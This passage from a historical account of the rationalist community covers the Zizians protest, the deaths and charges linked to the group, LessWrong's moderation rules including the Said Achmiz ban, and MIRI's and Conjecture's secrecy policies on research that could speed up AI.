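An emergency call led police to believe, wrongly, that the protesters had a gun, and they responded in force. Taylor had first heard that somebody close to CFAR made up the gun, but she wrote in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that the camp's administrators had made the call, although a CFAR executive had contacted police about the group before. After the four arrests, officers mistook a maintenance worker for a fifth protester at large with a hatchet, and a SWAT team came to evacuate the site.

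The protesters accused CFAR's employees of "swatting" them, which means making a false report to send armed police to someone. If Taylor's later version is right, someone other than CFAR's employees made the call that day. The earlier call helps explain why the protesters believed the accusation.

The protesters sued Sonoma County for wrongful arrest and excessive force, and said officers had denied them medication and mocked them for being transgender, but the suit was dismissed. In 2021 Taylor understood that the protesters might face long prison terms, but one of the four pleaded no contest to misdemeanours in 2026. That person told *Rolling Stone* they had broken off contact with the others in 2022, before the first killing, and no report connects that person with any of the deaths.

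After the protest, an anonymous member of the rationalist community published a warning that called the group a cult and named it the Zizians. People from CFAR spoke to newspapers later, after the killings had made the group notorious. Salamon compared its beliefs to those of a doomsday cult, and a CFAR employee said LaSota had sought out trans women who were isolated and vulnerable. These statements do not address the pamphlets' allegations about money and discrimination, and later criminal accusations against people who made those allegations do not disprove them.

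### The deaths and the charges

| Date and place | What happened | Charges and status in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2022, Vallejo, California | By his own account, several people attacked and stabbed Curtis Lind. He shot two of them and killed Emma Borhanian | Two people face a murder charge over Borhanian's death, on the theory that their attack led Lind to shoot. Trial due in January 2027 |
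| 31 December 2022, Chester Heights, Pennsylvania | Richard and Rita Zajko were shot dead at home | Their daughter Michelle Zajko has faced murder and conspiracy charges since June 2026. She says she is innocent |
| 17 January 2025, Vallejo | Lind was stabbed to death outside his property | A data scientist, then aged 22, faces a murder charge. No reported verdict |
| 20 January 2025, Coventry, Vermont | A shootout at a traffic stop killed the Border Patrol agent David Maland and Ophelia Bauckholt | Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murder. Prosecutors seek the death penalty |
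| 16 February 2025, Frostburg, Maryland | Police arrested LaSota, Zajko and Daniel Blank, who were living in box trucks | All three faced state trespassing, gun and drug charges. LaSota has pleaded not guilty to a federal gun charge. No reported verdict |

Newspapers usually describe the group as "linked to" six deaths, which readers may take to mean that its members killed six people. Two of the six, Borhanian and Bauckholt, belonged to the group's circle. Lind shot Borhanian, and a border agent shot Bauckholt.

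The California cases began as a rent dispute. Members of the group allegedly stopped paying their landlord, Lind, during the pandemic, and he sued them. He survived the attack in 2022 but lost the sight of one eye. He was later killed, and prosecutors say his killer wanted to stop him from testifying about the attack. In October 2026 a judge added a charge of attempted escape against one of the two people accused of the 2022 attack.

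In Vermont, a hotel employee reported two guests who carried guns and wore black tactical clothing, and officers watched them for several days, according to The Independent's *Members of Zizians group attend hearing ahead of Maryland trespassing trial*. Agents then stopped their car to check Bauckholt's immigration status. A government database apparently showed that her visa had expired, although it was still valid. Prosecutors accuse Youngblut of firing first. Zajko faces a separate charge of lying on her application to buy the gun that killed Maland. In September 2026 the court held a hearing on the exchange of evidence in Youngblut's case, the first hearing in the case for more than a year.

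The Pennsylvania case took the longest to bring. ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026) reported the charges on 24 June, three and a half years after the deaths. WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder* quotes the district attorney, Tanner Rouse, as admitting, "We don't have a smoking gun." A neighbour's doorbell camera had recorded two people arriving by car, one of whom said "Mom", and leaving nine minutes later. PhillyVoice's *Woman with ties to Zizians, a cultlike extremist group, charged with killing* (2026) adds that two shell casings from the house matched a gun fired at Zajko's home in Vermont. Police have not found the gun.

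The most damaging evidence is a list of mistakes that Zajko allegedly wrote after the killings. Law & Crime's *Mom trying to 'bury the hatchet' with daughter gunned down* reports that they included leaving the casings behind and failing to send fake text messages from the phones in Vermont. If the list is genuine and means what Rouse says, it would be hard to explain innocently, but the defence has not yet had the chance to challenge it at trial. Rouse said he was certain that Zajko was in the house, but he does not know who was with her or who fired. CBS News' *Daughter with ties to cultlike group charged in parents' murder in Pennsylvania* reports that Zajko had denied the killings in a 20-page handwritten letter, which her lawyer released in April 2025. In June 2026, Pennsylvania and Maryland had not yet agreed on when she would be brought to court in Pennsylvania.

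LaSota faces lesser charges. Borhanian reported her drowned in August 2022, but in January 2023 police investigating the Zajkos' deaths found her alive in a hotel in the Philadelphia area. They charged her with obstructing the investigation. A court released her on reduced bail, and she failed to appear that December. In Maryland, she is federally charged with possessing guns while a fugitive. Her lawyers argued that police had searched the trucks without a warrant, and that she was not trespassing because the landowner had given the three until the next day to leave. Prosecutors answered that officers had good enough reason to arrest them anyway.

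In March 2026 one of those lawyers asked for an evaluation of her competence to stand trial, and the judge agreed. LaSota objected that the same lawyer had earlier assured the court she was competent. Fenton (2026) reported on 12 November, in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, that she would represent herself.

### How people explain the violence

Commentators often blame the ideas for the crimes. LaSota did write at length about decision theory and moral duty, and the man accused of killing Lind dictated a letter to Yudkowsky from jail, saying he was no longer Yudkowsky's follower. Yudkowsky refused to read it, saying, "Audience should not be a reward for crime." He had applied much the same policy to threats on LessWrong in 2010.

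The letter shows that the accused man had read Yudkowsky and cared what he thought, but not that the reading made him violent. Nearly everyone who read the same essays has lived peacefully. Taylor had worked on decision theory professionally, and in 2017, when she was ill and afraid of MIRI, she found herself working out whether to submit to an imaginary gunman. She thought about her fear in the theory's terms, but she did not attack anyone. The kinds of motive that prosecutors suggest also existed long before these ideas. They describe a witness who was about to testify and a daughter who had fallen out with her parents. Ideas about never yielding could still have made a quarrel over rent harder to settle, though nobody has produced evidence that the accused reasoned about it in those terms.

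The evidence for the effect of isolation is better, at least in the order of events. The group lived apart from other rationalists, on boats and then in trucks, for years before the first death. Bauckholt and Youngblut cut off contact with their friends in the year or so before the shootout. In a comment that Taylor quoted in 2021, the writer Aella said that things usually went wrong among rationalists when a strong leader combined with an isolated splinter group and new norms. She was writing about Leverage before any of the six deaths, so she did not base the pattern on them. But people also withdraw when they fear the police or have already decided to do something their friends would try to stop. Borhanian's death may have brought the remaining members closer together. LaSota and Zajko grew close partly through grief over it, and Zajko's parents died less than seven weeks after Borhanian.

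Explanations based on the members' own histories have the least public evidence. The claim that LaSota chose vulnerable people came from an employee of CFAR, an organisation LaSota had attacked. Bauckholt had won a gold medal at an international programming contest for schoolchildren and worked as a trader in New York until 2023, so she had other choices. Taylor thought the group attracted unusually scrupulous people, who were constantly afraid of doing wrong, and did nothing to calm them. This is plausible, and Taylor shared the group's low opinion of CFAR and had also tried to start a separate group when she could not get through to its staff. In 2021 she still thought her judgement of CFAR had been correct, though she considered many of the actions that followed mistaken. People could evidently believe that the institutions were corrupt without turning to violence.

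Critics also say the community ignored warnings for too long. CFAR's committee did admit LaSota to the fellowship against Salamon's advice. But by the end of 2019, about three years before Lind was first attacked, CFAR had stopped inviting her, one of its executives had contacted the police, and anyone could read the anonymous warning online. Excluding LaSota earlier would have kept her from meeting some recruits at CFAR's events, but it might also have cut the group off sooner from people who could argue with it. After 2019, CFAR had little power over people living on private land. The courts had more power, and they released LaSota in 2023 while investigators still wanted to know what had happened to the Zajkos.

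## Written rules for posts and for research, 2012–2026

LessWrong's moderators can control what appears on the site, but not what users do elsewhere. In the site's first few years, Yudkowsky deleted whatever he thought was harmful, mostly without written rules. He began writing rules down in December 2012, after a user advocated violence against specific living people.

### The 2012 rules

Yudkowsky (2012), in *New censorship against hypothetical violence*, announced that moderators might delete any post or comment that advocated or "asked about" violence against identifiable real people or groups. They might also delete discussion of other crimes if the police actually enforced the laws against them on middle-class people, as with kidnapping but not smoking marijuana. He thought talking about such violence made it more likely and made the forum look bad. He asked readers only whether he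 had overlooked any consequences, not for a vote, and offered to bet on those consequences.

Users suggested many cases the rule could cover, including a communist's case for revolution. One user asked what it would have covered 250, 100 and 50 years earlier. Another answered that an abolitionist would have been foolish to shout his plans for freeing slaves in the town square. Someone else replied that it would not have been foolish to argue that freeing them by force was right. The rule needed to distinguish discussing a principle from planning an attack, because a person who "asks about" violence may be doing either.

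Other users worried that if nobody could openly argue for violence, readers might think the arguments were stronger than they are, and that a special rule might suggest LessWrong had a special problem. One student reconsidered a donation of about $100 to the Singularity Institute, less because of the rule than because Yudkowsky seemed to dismiss reasonable objections. Supporters said that many forums had similar rules without sliding into wider censorship, but they disagreed about whether to write the rule down. One trusted a thoughtful moderator more than a written rule that might apply to the wrong posts, while another wanted a list so that people whose posts were removed would feel less singled out.

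Yudkowsky then tried to write down the rest of his informal rules on the forum's wiki. He announced them in *Meta deletion policy* (Yudkowsky), a post he expected to have to delete before long. A user noticed that the policy's clause on information hazards excluded harm to mental health, the only harm anyone had reported from Roko's post. Moderators could still enforce the ban on the basilisk under another clause, which let them delete discussion of any topic they had asked people to drop. That clause was broad enough to make most of the others unnecessary. One user suggested stating openly in the policy that the moderators' judgement was final.

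The policy also stated that flashing lights in an episode of *Pokémon* had sent 685 children to hospital, and that most of them had seen the flashes on news reports about the episode. Because the example was public, a reader was able to check it, and found an account in which 618 children had already gone to hospital by 7:30 that evening, before the news programmes repeated the sequence. The story still showed that a warning can spread a hazard, but the policy had apparently exaggerated how many children the news reports harmed.

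Wei Dai, who owned another discussion group, said it had gone well for at least a decade with almost no moderation. He attributed his disagreement with Yudkowsky to differences in values and personality, and felt powerless to change anything. Someone else asked moderators to send people their deleted posts, since it seemed rude to destroy something a user had put effort into.

### The rules under a new team

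In 2017 a team led by Oliver Habryka relaunched the site as LessWrong 2.0. Habryka (2025) recalls in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* that users voted on whether to move to it or leave LessWrong as an archive. The new team allowed posts on almost any subject but kept many of them off the front page. It also reserved the right to remove, "to a very limited degree", material that seriously threatened the site's values, mission or culture. A moderator expected to use this power extremely rarely, but did not want to promise never to delete anything in case they later regretted it. The moderator added that authors kept access to whatever the team removed, as the user in 2012 had wanted. In most cases the team could unlist a post instead, so that only people with a link would find it.

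*Thoughts on the Scope of LessWrong's Infohazard Policies* (Pace, 2020), from March 2020, is the fullest statement of how the new team treats information hazards, and no later one seems to have replaced it. A user had asked the moderators to delete a post criticising the response of the CDC, the American public health agency, to the coronavirus. Pace refused. He imagined the objection was that readers who lost faith in the CDC might later ignore its advice to quarantine, and that some of them would die. He accepted that lives were at stake, but thought that honest criticism of powerful institutions saves more lives over time.

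If someone posted a design for a pathogen that could kill 1 per cent or more of the world's population, Pace would first move the post back to the writer's drafts, talk to the writer and introduce them to people who had studied the danger. If the writer didn't care about the harm, Pace would keep the post off LessWrong, partly because search engines rank the site highly. This procedure is much gentler than the one Yudkowsky followed in 2010 and attracts less attention.

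Pace found it harder to define the rule's limits. He first suggested that he would also remove advice on escaping a quarantine, then added a note withdrawing the example, because people who gave such advice might be protesting against a government they distrusted. A critic of the CDC post replied that Pace had answered the wrong complaint. The critic objected that the post contained factual errors and advised ignorant readers not to listen to the CDC, not that it might lead to the end of the world. Pace also said the team had thought about ways for people to privately vet ideas that might advance AI, the kind of hazard that mattered most to MIRI, but he did not say what moderators would do if someone posted such an idea without vetting it.

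Habryka has largely reversed the 2012 rule on violence. He explained his position in a discussion after a man threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He lets users advocate violence in general terms against fairly large groups, because he wants such plans in the open, where others can argue against them. If a user invited others to firebomb a particular office, he would probably delete the invitation and report it to the police. He decides the cases in between one at a time.

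A user called Samin, who disclosed earlier conflicts with Habryka, feared that violent people would find each other through the site. He also doubted that open discussion would change their minds, because the site limits how often users with low scores can post, which soon cuts off anyone arguing for an unpopular view. Habryka's supporters replied, as users had in 2012, that extremists would take silence for secret agreement. One wrote, "We know what happened the last time someone deleted a comment on LessWrong."

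### Authors as moderators

*[Meta] New moderation tools and moderation guidelines* (Habryka, 2018) gave authors with high enough scores the power to ban particular users from commenting on their posts. Authors could also announce how strictly they would moderate, with settings that included "Reign of Terror". The team wanted different authors to be able to hold discussions under different rules, and did not require everyone to be gentle.

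Raymond Arnold, another moderator, thought that people would write more if they enjoyed using the site. He thought it excessive to ban users from the whole forum when only some authors found them unbearable. He also thought that authors were not obliged to share their audience with anyone who wanted it, and that a banned critic could publish his own post. Arnold acknowledged a drawback, since people who read the original might never see the reply and authors have an interest in keeping good criticism away from their own work.

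Arnold was more worried about posts that tried to change the forum's rules of conduct. Duncan Sabien had written one about the basics of rational discussion while blocking a user who disagreed with him. Sabien then wrote another, "Killing Socrates", which Arnold considered a thinly veiled campaign against Said Achmiz, a user who could not reply under it. Arnold proposed that anyone writing such a post should have to let everyone comment.

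More generally, the team did not know how to handle bad criticism. In *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, Arnold (2023) asked how moderators should treat criticism that was poorly thought out or repeated old arguments, and how much people should know about the AI debate before joining it. He felt there was something "sketchy" about rejecting criticism at all. New users who know little about AI may waste other people's time, but if a forum admits only people familiar with its arguments, most of those who post will already accept them.

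### The ban on Said Achmiz

Achmiz had built ReadTheSequences, a site for Yudkowsky's essays, and GreaterWrong, an alternative way of reading LessWrong. He commented prolifically and often asked authors to define a term or give an example. Moderators had warned him about his manner since about 2017. The following year, Pace threatened to suspend him for a month if he again demanded a lot of explanation from a writer and gave little in return.

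In 2023 Achmiz and Sabien quarrelled across many threads. Arnold (2023), in *Moderation notes re recent Said Duncan threads*, wrote that the two had probably attracted more complaints than any other users since the relaunch, and suspended both until they agreed to change or accept limits. For three months, Achmiz could make only three comments a week on any one post. In July 2025 an author banned Achmiz from his posts, and Achmiz and others called the author a coward. On 22 August, Habryka banned Achmiz from the site for three years.

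Habryka complained that Achmiz repeatedly asked questions that looked harmless but implied that the author deserved blame if he failed to answer. He admitted that this pattern was hard to see in any one comment. Achmiz had said openly that "the author should be interpreted as ignorant" if he did not reply to a simple request for clarification. Habryka guessed that an adequate answer took about five times as long to write as the question. When the author did answer, Achmiz would dismiss the reply and, if accused of hostility, would say he was discussing only the subject. Some authors became dejected and probably stopped posting.

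Habryka also thought the voting misled them. Few people read far into a long argument, so a handful of committed users could decide which comments seemed popular. However, he had not looked at the voting records and would not have banned anyone for this alone.

Habryka justified the severity of the ban with an argument from the economics of crime. If someone gains *D* from an offence and has a probability *p* of being caught, a punishment deters them only if the harm to them exceeds *D*/*p*. When moderators catch one offence in ten, the punishment must be more than ten times the gain. Habryka thought moderators could rarely prove veiled hostility, so they should punish it more harshly than an open insult. The formula doesn't account for the risk of punishing innocent people. If hostility is hard to prove because the comments are ambiguous, moderators will also sometimes see it where there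 is none, and a harsher punishment makes those mistakes worse.

Habryka acknowledged that critics like Achmiz keep a forum's members from all praising one another, but he was more afraid that people on LessWrong would come to sneer at any new idea. Benjamin Hoffman, who had objected to the planned ban, found Achmiz insulting and thought his demands for rigour showed no sense of proportion.

Habryka wrote that he had spent around a hundred hours almost every year trying to get Achmiz to "understand and learn" how to comment well. Achmiz replied that Habryka had assumed what he needed to prove. Achmiz said he understood perfectly well and disagreed with the moderators about which rules a forum should have. Another defender argued that changing readers' opinions of a post is the whole purpose of intellectual debate, and that a moderator who punishes it is acting like a religious authority.

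In May 2026 a friend of Achmiz published a long defence, *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"*. The writer compared Achmiz to Socrates for knowing what he does not know, and said that most people sincerely believe they understand something until they try to explain it. This is a good reason to have someone on a forum who asks simple questions, but it does not address the complaint that Achmiz was rarely satisfied with the answers.

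Habryka had considered appointing independent judges but decided against it because good ones would be expensive, committees seldom work hard at decisions that don't affect them, and he wanted users to be able to argue with the person responsible. But he had been arguing with Achmiz for years, and had written about 40 comments in a single thread over one New Year. A party to the dispute therefore decided it, as with the ban on Richard Loosemore in 2006. Habryka was far more open about his decision than Yudkowsky had been. He published his reasons, listed the earlier warnings, promised to add Achmiz's response to the post, and gave him two weeks to reply in the comments.

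A user who disagrees with such a decision can complain to the moderators, leave, try to persuade Yudkowsky to appoint another head moderator, or try to persuade the board of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the site, to replace Habryka as chief executive. There is no other appeal. The team later unlisted a post connected with the ban, and a user objected that this broke the site's guidelines, though he understood why Habryka did not want to argue about the matter forever.

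Habryka drew general rules from the case for later moderators. Users are partly responsible for what many readers take them to imply, and should not win arguments by outlasting everyone else. Those who do useful work for LessWrong will get more tolerance, as Achmiz did. Moderators must also be able to "police the vibe" of a comment without explaining exactly which words produced it. This last rule leaves a lot to one person's judgement, though users now know that.

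### Conjecture's levels of secrecy

Research organisations also began to write down how they handled dangerous ideas. In July 2022 Conjecture, a London start-up working on AI alignment, published its internal policy so that outsiders could hold it to account and other organisations could improve on the policy. The policy covers only information that could speed up the arrival of AGI, such as a new technique for training neural networks faster, and explicitly excludes information that would only harm the company's reputation. Staff must also not reveal that Conjecture uses or is interested in such a technique, even if someone else has already published it. Revealing this would be what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

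When a project begins, its leader and a company-wide "infohazard coordinator" choose one of three levels.

| Level | Who may know | What else applies |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Named individuals, including the coordinator | Members may discuss only the details that all of them have agreed, in writing, to share more widely |
| Private | Named groups, such as everyone at Conjecture | No papers or forum posts. Staff should use this level sparingly because its boundaries are vague |
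| Public | Anyone | Conjecture assumes that it can never make the information secret again |

The coordinator is Connor Leahy, the chief executive. He and the project's leader consider what the project covers, where people have already written about it, who knows about it and who needs to know. Anyone may ask to start a project in secret, and Leahy must justify a refusal. Staff should also make a project secret if it could conceivably help improve AI capabilities.

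A member who wants to tell someone new about a secret project consults its leader and gives the other members a chance to object. If one of them objects, the coordinator decides. He can also veto a newcomer whom everyone else accepts, but he is supposed to do so only if he knows something they don't.

Conjecture explained its caution by calculating the chance that a group keeps its secrets. If each of 30 employees has a 99 per cent chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 74 per cent. At 95 per cent each it falls to 21 per cent, and at 90 per cent to 4 per cent. The calculation assumes that people leak independently. It supports telling fewer people and having fewer secrets to track, so the policy applies to whole projects where possible instead of individual ideas.

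Releasing a secret takes two steps. First, all the project's members and the coordinator must agree to make it private. Then, to publish it, all the members must agree again and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must approve. Conjecture was still looking for these outsiders and gave Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as possible examples. Because the members must be unanimous, one overcautious member can keep a useful result secret. If ten members each had an independent 95 per cent chance of agreeing, they would all agree only about 60 per cent of the time.

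Some of Conjecture's safeguards seem to be a response to complaints by former staff about other organisations. According to Jessica Taylor, MIRI researchers were not allowed to ask about each other's projects. Conjecture's researchers may say that they have a secret project, but nothing more. If someone asks directly, they should admit that the company has a secrecy policy and explain why. But the guidance also advises them to avoid implying that any secrets exist, so an employee might reasonably be unsure what to say.

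Conjecture also recognised that keeping secrets can make people stressed and lonely, especially if most of their friends are colleagues. It considered giving employees some work they could talk about, and telling a trusted person the outline of a secret project so that its members could confide in someone. But it guaranteed neither, and it thought it should generally avoid hiring people who found secrecy hard, so an employee who needed help might be afraid to ask.

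Under Conjecture's policy, anyone who deliberately leaks a secret loses their job, including executives. Leahy decides whether a leak was deliberate and must explain his decision to the people who know the secret. If he is the suspect, his deputy decides, perhaps with outside reviewers. The policy does not require these reviewers, though they matter because the deputy would be judging his own boss. Conjecture also planned to review the rules with its whole staff every three months.

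One reader pointed out that the document describes a process but gives little guidance on recognising a dangerous idea. Apart from its five examples, it leaves that judgement to the coordinator and the project leaders. MIRI's 2018 announcement explained at length why some ideas might be dangerous but gave much less detail about procedure.

| | MIRI, 2018 | Conjecture, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Most results stay inside the organisation | Secret if the work could conceivably improve AI's capabilities. Otherwise, the level chosen at the start |
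| Who decides on release | Someone has to decide explicitly, but the announcement does not say who | All the project's members, the coordinator and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Appeal | None described | The coordinator settles disputes about admitting people to a secret. Nobody can overrule a member who blocks its release |

### Whether to publish alignment research

Alignment researchers face this decision even if they never intend to make AI more powerful. Someone who works out how a neural network does a task may also learn how to build a network that does it better. In 2022, for example, researchers designing a new kind of language model tested their designs on a task based on "induction heads", a mechanism that Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, had found in existing models. This example shows that interpretability findings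 can be used in designing new models, but not how much they sped up progress.

The first argument for withholding such findings is that companies building AI have far more staff and computing power than the people trying to make it safe, so they may use a published insight sooner. MIRI also argued in 2018 that it is hard to tell beforehand which insights will help those companies, so a cautious researcher should wait. Conjecture added that AGI might be only a few years away and that developers were already racing towards it, so it particularly wanted to avoid speeding them up.

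The case for publishing is that alignment research does little good if the people who need it, including those at AI companies, never see it. MIRI's critics had already pointed out other drawbacks of secrecy, such as undetected mistakes and duplicated work. Conjecture conceded much of this in its own policy, where it called 99 per cent of ideas "brain food" whose entire value comes from sharing them.

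Both sides can agree that a finding would speed up AI and still disagree about whether to publish it. If safety researchers need ten more years and AGI will arrive in eight, they will finish two years too late. Publishing a finding that saves them three months would shorten that delay by two months if it brought AGI forward by one month, but lengthen it by two months if it brought AGI forward by five. The decision depends on the difference between the two effects and on whether the companies would soon have made the discovery themselves. Nobody can measure these quantities well, and researchers who have spent a year on a result have a reason to be optimistic about them.

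Researchers can also limit a finding to people they trust. Conjecture hoped that organisations with similar policies would be able to talk more freely, and thought the alignment field was small enough for fear of a ruined reputation to prevent most leaks. This approach lets some experts read a result without making it public. But it favours people who already have connections, and it will work less well as the field grows.

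Conjecture advised employees who did not know whether an idea was dangerous to assume that it was, and to consult the project's leader or the coordinator. Employees did not have to treat an idea as secret if it would help alignment and had only a very small chance of improving AI's capabilities, but if they had any doubt that it qualified, they were to follow the same procedure as for other uncertain ideas. A standard as strict as that of the LessWrong user who in 2010 objected to raising the risk of disaster by even a trillionth of a per cent would have left Conjecture's researchers almost unable to discuss their work with anyone.
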